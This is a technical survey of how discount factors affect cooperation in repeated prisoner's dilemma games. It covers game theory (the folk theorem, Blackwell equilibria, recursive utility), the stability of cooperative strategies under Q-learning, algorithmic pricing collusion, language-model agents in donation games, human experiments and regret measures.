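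However, tit-for-tat's threat is not credible. If a partner defects once and both players then follow tit-for-tat, they take turns defecting forever. The player whose turn it is to retaliate would get 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on by retaliating, but could restore permanent mutual cooperation by forgiving the defection, which it prefers at any γ above 1/3. Geng and colleagues find that the best reply to tit-for-tat is unconditional cooperation when γ is above c/b and unconditional defection when γ is below it, so tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in their sense.

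### What the folk theorem permits

Grim trigger supports much more than mutual cooperation. Suppose player A alternates between defecting and cooperating while player B always cooperates, and both defect forever if either departs from this pattern. A averages 2.5 per round and B averages 0.5. B is most tempted to defect when A cooperates, because it could then get 3 at once and 0 afterwards instead of 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on. It stays with the pattern if γ is at least about 0.77. Tolerating an exploitative partner therefore doesn't take much more patience than cooperating with an equal one.

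The folk theorem generalises this example. It uses each player's minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player that replies as well as it can. In the donation game this is 0, because a player that defects never receives less. Fudenberg and Maskin consider an infinitely repeated game in which players see all past moves. They prove that if the stage game can produce a combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than its minmax payoff, some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields exactly those payoffs when γ is close enough to 1. The exact result requires a public random device, such as a coin that everyone can see. Without one, players can come as close to those payoffs as they like by alternating between outcomes.

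With two players, the proof uses a punishment of fixed length. After any deviation, each player holds the other to its minmax payoff for a set number of rounds, and then both return to the original pattern. If someone deviates during the punishment, it starts again. The punishment must be long enough to deter deviation but short enough that players would rather complete it than restart it. This balance matters less under average reward, because players can enforce each punishment with the threat of a much longer one. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which such escalating punishments fail at every γ below 1, because punishing hurts the punisher more than the offender and distant rounds add too little to the next threat.

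With three or more players, the theorem also requires the set of payoffs above the minmax to have as many dimensions as there are players. Fudenberg and Maskin show how the theorem can fail without this condition, using a game in which three players always receive identical payoffs. Any two of them can hold the third to 0, but they also get 0 themselves, and nobody can reward them for doing so without rewarding the offender too. No equilibrium payoff in this game falls below 1/4, however patient the players are.

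In the donation game, patient players can therefore end up almost anywhere between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, or at outcomes where one player averages nearly 2.67 and the other barely more than 0. Defecting in every round also remains an equilibrium at every γ. A higher γ makes cooperation possible but also adds exploitative equilibria, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over another. Garrido-Merchán concludes that reporting that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of a repeated prisoner's dilemma conveys almost nothing unless the report also says which one.

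The theorem needs stronger assumptions if players see only a noisy public signal of what everyone did, such as a market price. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) adds the condition that the signals make it possible to distinguish one player's deviations from another's. For some combinations of actions, a deviation by one player must never produce the same signal probabilities as a deviation by another.

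*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that violates this condition. A good signal appears with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both defect, so a bad signal does not reveal who defected. In the donation game, defecting gains a player 1 and raises the probability of a bad signal by only 0.1. Deterring defection therefore requires each bad signal to reduce a player's later payoffs by 10. Bad signals also appear in a tenth of the rounds in which both cooperate, so this punishment lowers each player's expected payoff from 2 to 1 per round, and more patience does not raise it.

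### Known and uncertain endings

All of these equilibria depend on players being able to punish defection in later rounds. If both players know that the game lasts exactly 1,000 rounds, they defect in round 1,000, since nothing comes after it. Their moves in round 999 then can't affect what happens in round 1,000, so they defect in round 999 as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. It holds at any γ, and even for players who add up their payoffs without discounting, so they defect throughout the game however patient they are.

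The argument depends on the stage game having only one equilibrium. If it has several, players can reward good behaviour by finishing with an equilibrium that both like and punish bad behaviour by finishing with a worse one. Fudenberg and Maskin cite work by Benoit and Krishna, and by Friedman, that gets results like the folk theorem this way in finitely repeated games.

If the ending is uncertain and the game continues after each round with constant probability q, then q acts like a discount factor. Grim trigger can therefore sustain cooperation among players with no impatience once q reaches 1/3. A game with q = 1/3 lasts only 1.5 rounds on average, but cooperation can survive in it and not in a game of exactly 1,000 rounds, because the players never know that a round is the last. If the players are also impatient, with discount factor γ, the product γq must reach 1/3. With γ = 0.6 and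 q = 0.5, the product is 0.3, so cooperation fails even though either factor alone would be high enough.

The chance of continuing must also stay high. Suppose it drops permanently to 0.2 after round 50. The players cannot sustain cooperation from then on, because cooperation requires a chance of at least 1/3. Backward induction from round 50 then rules out cooperation in the earlier rounds too.

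A known final round undermines cooperation less if the players are slightly unsure about each other. Fudenberg and Maskin suppose that each player has a small probability of being "crazy", which can mean following grim trigger to the end regardless of its payoffs. Suppose this probability is 1% and ordinary players add up their payoffs without discounting. Defecting against a partner that has cooperated so far yields at most 3 in total, because both players defect from then on. With n rounds left, following grim trigger yields 2n if the partner is crazy and at worst −1 if it is not, so the expected total is at least 0.01 × 2n − 0.99. This exceeds 3 once n reaches 200. In a game of 1,000 rounds, ordinary players therefore cooperate for at least the first 800.

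This doesn't make cooperation the natural outcome, though. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that the right kind of craziness, however small its probability, can support any of the payoffs that the folk theorem allows if the game is long enough.

### Equilibria for players unsure of the discount factor

Players often do not know γ exactly, because it may reflect the chance that a relationship continues or interest rates that nobody can predict. A "player" may also be a firm or a country whose members differ in patience. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore study Blackwell equilibria, which remain equilibria at every γ close enough to 1. Players need to know only that γ is high enough, and all sufficiently patient members of a group can agree on one strategy.

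If players see every move, this requirement rules out little in the donation game. Grim trigger (threshold 1/3) and win-stay, lose-shift (threshold 1/2) both meet it, and so does the pattern in which B averages only 0.5.

The requirement does exclude most randomising. For example, a forgiving version of tit-for-tat always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability p after the partner defects. Against this strategy, a player that defects gains 1 now and loses an expected 3(1 − p) in the next round. It is willing to randomise only if 3γ(1 − p) = 1, which at γ = 0.9 means p ≈ 0.63. With these values, it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for both players to use the strategy. With the same p, a player would rather always forgive at γ = 0.95, and would rather always defect at γ = 0.85.

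Cavounidis and colleagues prove that this fragility is general. The difference in discounted payoff between two actions is a power series in γ, with one term for each round. If a player is indifferent at every γ in some interval, the series is 0 throughout it, so every term must be 0. The term for the present round is the difference in immediate payoff, so a player in a Blackwell equilibrium randomises only among actions with the same immediate payoff. In the donation game, defecting always gives an immediate payoff 1 higher than cooperating, so players in a Blackwell equilibrium never randomise.

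Which payoffs can be sustained depends on whether punishers need to randomise. Cavounidis and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games in which players see every move, but with a modified minmax payoff that lets punishers mix only actions with equal immediate payoffs. In one of their examples, punishers can hold a player's payoff to 0.5 if they randomise freely, but only to 0.75 under this restriction. In the donation game, punishers need only defect, so the modified minmax is still 0 and every payoff pair above 0 can be sustained.

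Not knowing γ exactly does more harm when players observe each other's actions with noise. In the example with good and bad public signals, occasional random defection raises the best equal payoff from 1 to about 1.04, because mutual defection makes a bad signal far more likely and so exposes defectors. Players who don't know γ exactly lose this gain. A folk theorem still holds for Blackwell equilibria with public signals, but only if the signals identify deviators well enough when players don't randomise.

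Cavounidis and colleagues consider games in which each player sees only a private signal. They assume that every signal is possible after every combination of moves and that the players' signals are independent given those moves. Under these conditions, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is defection in every round. Yet Matsushima proved an ordinary folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent private signals in 2004.

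The difference again comes from whether a player is indifferent between punishing and forgiving. If the strategies don't randomise, a player that expects its partner to cooperate will attribute a bad signal to noise and learn nothing from it about what the partner saw. It will therefore punish only if it is indifferent, which in the prisoner's dilemma is possible only at particular values of γ.

### When patience depends on payoffs

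The folk theorem also assumes that a player's γ stays the same whatever happens in the game. Kochov and Song (2023), in *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility*, let it vary with the outcome of each round. If aₜ is the pair of moves in round t, g(aₜ) the player's payoff and β(aₜ) the discount factor that applies after that round, the player values a path at

g(a₀) + β(a₀)g(a₁) + β(a₀)β(a₁)g(a₂) + …

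Suppose players become more patient when they do better. For example, let β be 0.8 after the partner exploits the player, 0.9 after mutual cooperation and 0.95 after the player exploits the partner. We scale the payoffs so that repeating these outcomes forever is worth −1, 2 and 3 respectively, as in the running game.

Suppose the players toss a coin to choose between mutual cooperation and an outcome in which B exploits A, either once, keeping the result forever, or again every round. With a constant γ, both methods give A an expected value of 0.5 and B 2.5. With these changing discount factors, a single toss gives the same values, but repeated tosses give A only 0 and B about 2.33. A player discounts the future more heavily after a bad round, which lowers the value of any better rounds that follow, so both players prefer the single toss. Kochov and Song raise patience while keeping the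 ratios between the values of 1 − β fixed, which leaves these figures unchanged.

The single toss is efficient, since no alternative makes one player better off without making the other worse off, but no equilibrium can sustain it. If the coin favours B, A would get −1 forever by complying and can secure 0 by defecting, so A defects however patient it is. Kochov and Song prove that when players become more patient as they do better, permanent mutual cooperation is the only efficient outcome that an equilibrium can sustain in the prisoner's dilemma. They prove the same for players who have a constant discount factor but care more about smooth payoffs over time than about avoiding risk.

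If players instead become less patient as they do better, repeated tosses are better than a single one. For some payoffs, both players then do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating, and they can sustain this alternation if they are patient enough.

Kochov and Song also prove a folk theorem. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any path on which each player's remaining value is always at least some fixed amount above what it could guarantee itself. Such paths need not be efficient, and permanent defection is still an equilibrium. Even where mutual cooperation is the only efficient outcome that players can sustain, patience does not ensure that they choose it.

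## What learning agents do at different discount factors

Patient players have many possible equilibria, but a learning agent develops its behaviour through repeated adjustment rather than by choosing among them. It starts with arbitrary estimates, updates them after each batch of play, and settles when further updates no longer change its behaviour. The discount factor determines which patterns of play can remain stable as agents keep learning. Whether they reach a cooperative pattern also depends on how they explore, how fast they learn and where they start.

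### Strategies that are stable under learning

Geng and colleagues analyse two Q-learners in the repeated donation game. Each player observes both moves of the last round. With probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random. Otherwise it picks the action with the higher value in its Q-table for those moves. A strategy specifies the higher-valued action after each possible pair of moves.

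To test a strategy, they suppose that both players use it and work out the values at which the entries would settle. For an action a after an observation o,

Q(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ × (the expected value of Q(o′, g(o′)))

where R(o, a) is the expected payoff, o′ is the next pair of moves, and g(o′) is the action that the strategy prescribes there. These equations, one for each observation and action, form a Bellman system with exactly one solution. The strategy passes the test if the prescribed action has a strictly higher value than the alternative after every observation.

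With γ = 0.9 and almost no exploration, the action that win-stay, lose-shift prescribes is worth more than the alternative. After mutual cooperation, the strategy prescribes cooperating, which yields 2 in every round, a discounted total of 20. Defecting yields 3, then 0 when both players defect, and then mutual cooperation resumes, for a total of 3 + 0.81 × 20 = 19.2. After a round in which the moves differed, the strategy prescribes defecting, which is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, while cooperating is worth −1 + 0.81 × 20 = 15.2. The strategy fails at γ = 0.4, because after mutual cooperation defecting is worth 3.53 and cooperating only 3.33.

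A strategy that passes is stable because a Q-learner changes its behaviour only when one entry overtakes the other. Close to the solution, small errors do not change which entry is larger, so both players keep acting the same way. Garrido-Merchán's condition for treating the other player as part of the environment then holds, and each learner's entries return to the solution. The guarantee holds for small learning rates and starting points near the solution. The same test identifies stable strategies for actor–critic learners.

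When exploration is rare, only three strategies pass. Always defecting passes at every γ, grim trigger passes if γ exceeds c/b, and win-stay, lose-shift passes if γ exceeds c/(b − c). The last two conditions are the equilibrium thresholds from the previous section, which are 1/3 and 1/2 in the running game.

Tit-for-tat is unstable at every γ. Against a partner that copies the last move, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round, whatever happened in the round before. So if cooperating is worthwhile after the partner cooperates, it is also worthwhile after the partner defects, yet tit-for-tat cooperates only after the partner cooperates. Unconditional cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat when γ is above 1/3, but it is also unstable because a partner loses nothing by exploiting it.

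This result applies to agents that learn one action at a time. In another simulation, Geng and colleagues let agents choose among 100 complete strategies, each of which responds to the partner's last move. They scored each strategy by its long-run average payoff, without discounting. The population moved from always defecting to tit-for-tat, and then to generous tit-for-tat, which forgives about a quarter of defections. It then cycled among generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does the opposite of tit-for-tat, while the rate of cooperation stayed close to 1.

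### Why very patient learners abandon grim trigger

Exploration shifts these thresholds because a partner's random actions will sometimes break the pattern. Geng and colleagues' formulas give the following ranges of γ for the running game.

| Strategy | Almost no exploration | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | every γ | every γ | every γ |
| Grim trigger | above 0.33 | 0.34 to 0.995 | 0.39 to 0.97 |
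| Win-stay, lose-shift | above 0.50 | above 0.51 | above 0.65 |
| Tit-for-tat | none | none | none |

Grim trigger now holds only up to some value of γ. Suppose that ε is 0.01 and both players are punishing. The partner cooperates by accident in about one round out of 200. If the player also cooperates in that round, mutual cooperation resumes and lasts for about 200 rounds, until the partner defects by accident. This is worth nearly 400 to a player that hardly discounts, so a 1-in-200 chance of it is worth nearly 2, while cooperating lowers the player's payoff in that round by only 1. At γ = 0.999 the chance is still worth about 1.6, so the player would rather keep cooperating than punish. At γ = 0.9 it is worth less than 0.1, so the player keeps punishing.

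In the running game, grim trigger can fail in this way only when γ exceeds 0.96, an effective horizon of 25 rounds. Win-stay, lose-shift has no upper limit on γ, since it returns to cooperation without relying on an accident. However, once the exploration rate ε passes about 0.23, no γ below 1 makes it stable.

### Cooperation without foresight

Learners can also cooperate for reasons unrelated to the future. When two Q-learners without memory play the donation game, each faces the same situation in the next round whatever it does. The future therefore adds the same amount to both entries in its Q-table, and γ doesn't affect the difference between them. Defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating at every γ and every exploration rate ε. Geng and colleagues still find a second resting point, where the players mostly cooperate, whenever ε is below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 0.42 in the running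 game.

This happens because a player updates the entry for an action only when it takes that action. While both players mostly cooperate, the entry for defecting changes slowly. If it overtakes the entry for cooperating, both players switch to defecting, earn almost nothing, and the entry for defecting falls fast. The entry for cooperating hardly changes because the players rarely cooperate, so it still reflects their earlier mutual cooperation. It is soon the higher entry again, and both players switch back. At ε = 0.1, cooperation is the higher-rated action about 97% of the time.

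The calculation assumes that the two players start with identical entries, and they reach this point only if those entries are optimistic enough. Geng and colleagues call this point a pseudo-equilibrium because insufficient exploration and biased estimates sustain it even though defection remains the better action. It exists even at γ = 0, so an experimenter who sees two learners cooperate can set γ to 0, or remove their memory, and check whether they still cooperate. If they do, the threat of retaliation was not needed to produce the cooperation.

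More exploration destroys the pseudo-equilibrium, but in other games it can help genuine cooperation. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies actor–critic learners that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random. A learner's preference for an action grows with that action's advantage in value and fades at a rate set by the bonus, so old advantages gradually lose influence. In a prisoner's dilemma where defection degrades a shared environment, an intermediate bonus weakened strong preferences for defecting, which kept the environment productive and raised the value of cooperating. When the agents gave future payoffs enough weight, learners no longer converged to the defecting outcome.

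The same analysis shows that patience can make learning less orderly. Without exploration, a set of starting policies can change shape as learning proceeds, but a weighted measure of its volume stays constant, so the set cannot shrink to a single point where every player randomises. In a two-state version of Matching Pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the learners' policies followed regular cycles at low γ, which became irregular and eventually chaotic as γ rose. The exploration bonus suppressed the chaos and brought the learners to a mixed equilibrium.

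### Which stable outcome learners reach

Always defecting is stable at every γ, so two learners that start there would stay if each update followed its expected direction exactly. In the main simulations by Geng and colleagues, however, the agents moved from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. They played a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, and every initial entry favoured defection. Exploration fell from 1 to 0.01 across the 100 runs. Grim trigger was not stable in these runs because they used γ = 0.999, and its upper limit for this game at ε = 0.01 is about 0.985.

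The agents can leave because each update uses a limited sample of rounds and is therefore noisy. The noise shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size. Geng and colleagues isolate its effect in a one-shot Stag Hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Their payoffs are 4 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. When exploration is rare and batches are large, the rate at which learners leave each outcome depends mainly on the batch size B and the learning rate α:

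- they leave cooperation at a rate of roughly exp(−4B/α);
- they leave defection at a rate of roughly exp(−B/(16α)).

These learners leave defection far more easily than they leave cooperation, so in the long run they spend most of their time cooperating. But both rates of leaving fall exponentially with the batch size B, and learners that start in defection with large batches may stay there throughout training. The game is one-shot, so γ has no effect. Two experiments with the same game and γ can therefore show different rates of cooperation just because one collected more rounds between updates.

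A more general result confirms that learning by itself does not single out cooperation. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) considers players that remember a fixed number of recent rounds. It first shows that, for discount factors close enough to 1, such players have strict subgame-perfect equilibria with payoffs arbitrarily close to any combination the folk theorem allows, with minmax payoffs computed without random punishments. In a strict equilibrium, any player who deviates gets a lower payoff. Folk-theorem equilibria often leave a player indifferent at some point about whether to deviate, but one extra round of punishment removes the indifference.

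They then prove that independent Q-learners can stay at such an equilibrium. If the players' Q-values start close enough to the equilibrium values and the learning rate is small enough, the highest-rated actions remain the equilibrium actions forever with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The learning rate for each Q-value must also fall in inverse proportion to the number of times the player has updated it. A parallel theorem covers a family of policy-gradient methods, but those learners may end up with different plans for histories that never occur, because no experience corrects such plans.

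In the donation game, the theorem covers mutual cooperation and also the exploitative arrangement in which one player averages 2.5 and the other 0.5. Permanent defection is a strict equilibrium too, so learners that start near it can stay there. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that algorithmic collusion is "an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning", but their theorems show only that learners can keep a collusive arrangement once they are close to it. The researchers leave to future work how large a set of starting points leads to each equilibrium, and how fast. A designer would need to know this to predict the outcome of a training run that starts from random values.

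### Larger groups and reputations

When players do not meet the same partner again, later partners can still punish a defection if they know the defector's reputation. Geng and colleagues analyse agents that help a partner in good standing and refuse one in bad standing, where a player's standing depends only on its last action. An agent that cannot see its partner's reputation treats the partner as good. The strategy is stable if γ multiplied by the probability of seeing the reputation exceeds c/b, so seeing reputations less often has the same effect as lowering γ. In the running game, γ must exceed 0.33 if reputations are always visible and 0.37 if they are visible 90% of the time.

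Adding members to a group can make cooperation unstable, however patient the agents are. In a public goods game, each member can contribute 1 to a pool, which is multiplied and divided equally among the members. Geng and colleagues set the multiplier to 2.8 in a prosperous environment and 1.2 in a degraded one. Each defector raises the chance of degradation, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. In a group of four, unconditional cooperation is stable only if γ exceeds 0.75. In a group of five, γ would have to exceed about 1.4, which is impossible because a discount factor can't be greater than 1.

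In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied γ directly in a reputation model. They placed 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and observed how many of the five players, including itself, had cooperated. The payoffs were 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1 + b for exploiting and −b for being exploited. This is a donation game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by b and raises the other player's by 1 + b, and the running game corresponds to b = 0.5. Cooperating raised an agent's reputation by a fixed step and defecting lowered it.

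At γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the population reached full cooperation for b up to 0.42. At higher values it collapsed into defection, except near b = 0.47, where it could end in either cooperation or defection depending on the random start. Zhao and colleagues also fixed b at 0.42 and varied both γ and the learning rate between 0.02 and 0.98. Cooperation emerged only where γ was large and the learning rate was small. With γ held at 0.9, raising the learning rate moved the population from high cooperation to full defection. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to fast learners overwriting their past experience and settling too early on whatever is rewarded in the short term.

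This sweep is weaker evidence about patience than it looks, because the agents do not learn from their own payoffs alone. Each agent's reward is a weighted average of its own payoff and its neighbours' average payoff, and the weight on the neighbours equals their average reputation. Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by b and raises the neighbours' average by (1 + b)/4. At b = 0.42, even a myopic agent therefore gets a higher reward by cooperating once its neighbours' average reputation exceeds about 0.54. Reputations start at 0.5 on average, so a high γ may help mainly by raising them slightly, to that threshold. The experiment can't show how patient agents would have to be to cooperate if they counted only their own payoffs.

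### Losing cooperation above the threshold

A γ above the threshold does not guarantee that cooperation lasts through further training. In the reward-scaling experiments by Hao and colleagues, cooperation sometimes broke down even though the scaling constant s cancels out of the required discount factor:

(sT − sR)/(sT − sP) = (T − R)/(T − P)

One of the two environments is a game of production and exchange between two agents, in three versions. In all three, cooperation is profitable and compatible with each agent's incentives, by a margin that ranges from 0.416 down to 0.015. The other environment is a small version of a game in which agents must give up some harvesting to clean a shared resource.

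Geng and colleagues' stability result does not exclude such losses. It assumes that a learner stores a separate entry for each observation and action, so an error in one entry does not affect the others. In a neural network, many estimates share the same parameters, so correcting one can change which action the learner chooses for other observations.

Even when Hao and colleagues stopped errors in the payoff estimate from directly changing the part of the network that chooses actions, the errors could still have a weaker effect. Many training programs limit the total size of each update, so large errors in the payoff estimate also shrink the adjustment to the policy. The evidence that updates pushed the policy towards the edge of cooperation was clear in the cleaning game but weaker in the exchange game, where it depended on the optimiser.

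### Pricing algorithms

Economists have studied the same questions in markets where software sets prices. In these markets, cooperation between sellers means high prices, at the expense of buyers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had Q-learning algorithms with a discount factor of 0.95 compete in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the experimenters forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and prices then climbed back. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues cite this work and a study of German petrol retailing as evidence that algorithms can coordinate on high prices through reward and punishment.

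Their own theorem makes that reading more credible, because it shows that such a scheme can be stable for independent learners. The pseudo-equilibrium may explain some high prices differently. Algorithms with no memory cannot punish anything, yet Banchio and Mantegazza studied how cooperation emerges among them. A high average price at γ = 0.95 is consistent with either explanation. The forced price cut is more informative than the average price, since retaliation followed by a return to high prices requires the algorithms to respond to what happened before. The difference also matters to a regulator, because requiring algorithms to explore more might remove cooperation that rests on stale estimates, but win-stay, lose-shift can survive an exploration rate of 10%, as the table above shows.

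### Language models told about the future

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, ran a donation game among agents built on language models. In each round, a donor decides whether to help a recipient. The two then swap roles and move on to new partners. No pair meets twice, so agents cannot retaliate directly. In the main version, the recipient posts a public message about the donor's behaviour, which later donors can read.

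Cooperation can be an equilibrium if donors help only recipients with clean records. A donor that helps loses c now and gains b in the next round, when it is the recipient. A donor that refuses keeps c but forgoes b in the next round and the payoffs from later cooperation. Helping is worthwhile if γb is at least c, so the threshold for γ is c/b, the same as for grim trigger. Zhu and colleagues prove this for both full public information and truthful gossip. If only the two participants learn what the donor did, or if the game has a known last round, defection in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

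Without gossip, only some models behaved as this theory predicts. DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and LLaMA 4 Maverick never helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped in 8% of cases and GPT-4o Mini in 36%, although nobody could reward them for it. Across their experiments, Zhu and colleagues report that reasoning models withheld help when nothing supported future reciprocity and gave it when a reputation made helping beneficial, while chat models often helped even when it was against their interest.

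In Q-learning, the discount factor γ multiplies the estimated future payoff at every update, so it shapes behaviour whether or not the agent represents the number. The language models in these experiments do not update their parameters during the game. They read a description of the game and their objective, reflect on it in writing, and keep those reflections for later rounds. A stated γ can influence a choice only if the model takes it into account in that reasoning, and the model's habits come from earlier training with other rewards. Comparing a model's answers at two stated values of γ therefore tests how well it acts on a description of incentives, while comparing agents trained at two values tests the effect of the incentives themselves.

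The short length of play widens the gap. The scores in the games without gossip imply that each agent acted as donor four times, so play stopped after eight rounds. The discounted returns match a γ of 0.99. At that value, about 92% of the weight in an endless game falls after round eight, so nearly all of the future that should motivate these agents is described to them but never played.

### People told the chance of another round

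Laboratory experiments on people have a similar design. After each round, the game continues with a probability that the participants know. Impatience hardly matters over a session of an hour or two, so this continuation probability serves as γ. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), Dal Bó and Fréchette surveyed such experiments and found that people cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue. Even when cooperation is an equilibrium, the cooperation rate is not always high. Cooperation becomes common when it remains attractive to a player who is unsure what the partner will do.

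In the donation game, this uncertainty raises the continuation probability q at which cooperating is worthwhile. Suppose that a player thinks its partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect. If total payoffs are multiplied by 1 − q to put them on the scale of one round, grim trigger earns 2 against a partner that plays grim trigger and −(1 − q) against one that always defects. Always defecting earns 3(1 − q) against the first partner and 0 against the second. Grim trigger therefore has the higher average only if q exceeds 1/2, although mutual cooperation is an equilibrium whenever q is at least 1/3. When q is between 1/3 and 1/2, players can sustain cooperation but take a considerable risk by starting it.

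Noisy learners respond to the same kind of risk. In the Stag Hunt, Geng and colleagues find that Q-learners spend more time cooperating when cooperation is the better choice against a partner equally likely to cooperate or defect. If learners chose between grim trigger and permanent defection as whole strategies, this condition would again be γ > 1/2. Learners are unlikely to match people closely, however. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that the strategies people use most include tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defecting, but learners that adjust one action at a time cannot keep playing tit-for-tat at any γ.

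### Whether a cooperation rate measures the algorithm or the discount factor

A reported rate of cooperation may reflect the researcher's choice of γ as much as the algorithm. With rare exploration in the running game, the same Q-learning program has no stable cooperative strategy at γ = 0.3, only grim trigger at 0.4, and both grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift at 0.6. A researcher who reports only one value of γ could therefore make the program look selfish or cooperative.

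Published simulations often use discount factors far from the range where the choice of value matters. Geng and colleagues ran all their main simulations at γ = 0.999, although win-stay, lose-shift needs a γ of only 0.25 when the benefit is 5 and the cost is 1. Their results show that very patient learners can escape from defection, but not whether cooperation breaks down at the predicted threshold. Testing that would require runs at values such as 0.2 and 0.3.

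But the objection overstates the effect of γ. Batch size changes how quickly learners leave defection in a game where γ has no influence, changing only the learning rate can switch Zhao and colleagues' population from cooperation to defection, and learners that explore too little may cooperate 90% of the time even at γ = 0. A single cooperation rate therefore reflects all the settings together. To draw a conclusion about an algorithm, a researcher has to hold the other settings fixed and report how cooperation changes as γ crosses the threshold, starting from both cooperation and defection, with γ = 0 as a control.

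How much the objection matters also depends on what γ stands for. If γ is the chance that the agents will meet again, it is part of the game, and the rate of cooperation at that value is what the researcher wants to know. If the researcher chose 0.999 because training worked well with it, the result may not carry over to agents that expect only ten more rounds together.

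## Regret when opponents respond to past play

Many guarantees for learning algorithms contain no discount factor. No algorithm can guarantee the highest possible total payoff against unknown opponents, so theorists compare its total with a benchmark, usually the total that the best single action would have earned over the same rounds. The shortfall is the algorithm's regret. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average shortfall per round shrinks to 0, and the algorithm has "no regret".

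A no-regret guarantee still involves two choices about time. The first is to weight all T rounds equally. Because only the average shortfall against the benchmark has to vanish as T grows, a loss of any finite size does not affect the guarantee, as under the long-run average reward. The second is how to assume the opponents would have played against a different action. The benchmark usually assumes they would have made the same moves, which leaves out the later reactions that a discount factor would have weighted.

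### External regret

Let a_t and b_t be the moves of the player and its partner in round t, and let u(a, b) be the player's payoff. External regret after T rounds is

R(T) = max over a of [u(a, b₁) + … + u(a, b_T)] − [u(a₁, b₁) + … + u(a_T, b_T)]

The partner's moves are the same in both sums, which makes sense if the partner ignores what the player does. If the partner reacts, the benchmark describes an impossible situation, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. In the benchmark, the player makes different moves, but the partner still responds to the ones the player actually made.

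In the donation game, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against any given move. The best fixed action is therefore to defect, and external regret equals the number of rounds in which the player cooperated. A player that always defects has zero external regret against any partner. Against tit-for-tat, that player earns 3 in the first round and 0 in every later round.

| Play against tit-for-tat for 100 rounds | Total payoff | External regret | Shortfall if the partner's reactions count |
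|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3 | 0 | 197 |
| Always cooperate | 200 | 100 | 0 |

A player that cooperates in k rounds against tit-for-tat earns 2k, plus 3 if it defects in the last round. Except in the last round, reducing its external regret by 1 lowers its payoff by 2.

In the donation game, an algorithm with no external regret must cooperate in a vanishing share of rounds against every partner. In the long run it plays like a myopic agent, although its guarantee weights all rounds equally. When two such algorithms play each other, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of moves from which neither gains by switching to one fixed action while the other's moves stay the same. In the donation game, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

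*Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) tested how well external regret predicts payoffs. Crandall paired six learning algorithms with four others for 1,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Against three of the four, algorithms with lower regret tended to earn more. The fourth, S, adjusts an aspiration level, and algorithms with higher regret earned substantially more against it. Regret predicted payoffs even less well in Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way.

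### Response regret

Zinkevich proposed response regret in 2005 to account for how an action affects the next few rounds as well as the present one. Suppose a player and a tit-for-tat partner are both defecting. If the player cooperates once, it loses 1 in the present round and gains 3 in the next. External regret counts only the loss, but a measure that includes the next round counts a net gain of 2, so permanent defection has regret under that measure.

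The number of rounds the measure covers acts as an effective horizon, and someone has to choose it. If a partner resumes cooperation only after five cooperative rounds in a row, the player gives up 1 in each of those rounds before it gets anything back. Defection would still score better under a measure that covers fewer than six rounds.

Minimising response regret also takes a lot of memory. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that Zinkevich's method uses strategies that depend on the whole history of play. This makes the optimisation problem convex, so a learner can solve it by steady improvement without getting stuck. But the memory needed to store a strategy grows exponentially with the length of the history. In the donation game, each round has four possible pairs of moves, so there are about a million possible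 histories after ten rounds.

### Policy regret

Policy regret replaces the player's entire past. Let u_t(a₁, …, a_t) be the payoff in round t as a function of all the player's moves so far, including the effect of those moves on the opponent. In terms of payoffs, the definition that Arora and colleagues give in their 2012 paper is

P(T) = max over a of [u₁(a) + u₂(a, a) + … + u_T(a, …, a)] − [u₁(a₁) + u₂(a₁, a₂) + … + u_T(a₁, …, a_T)]

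Policy regret accounts for how the opponent would have responded to the action under comparison. Always defecting against tit-for-tat for 100 rounds has a policy regret of 197, the last figure in the table above.

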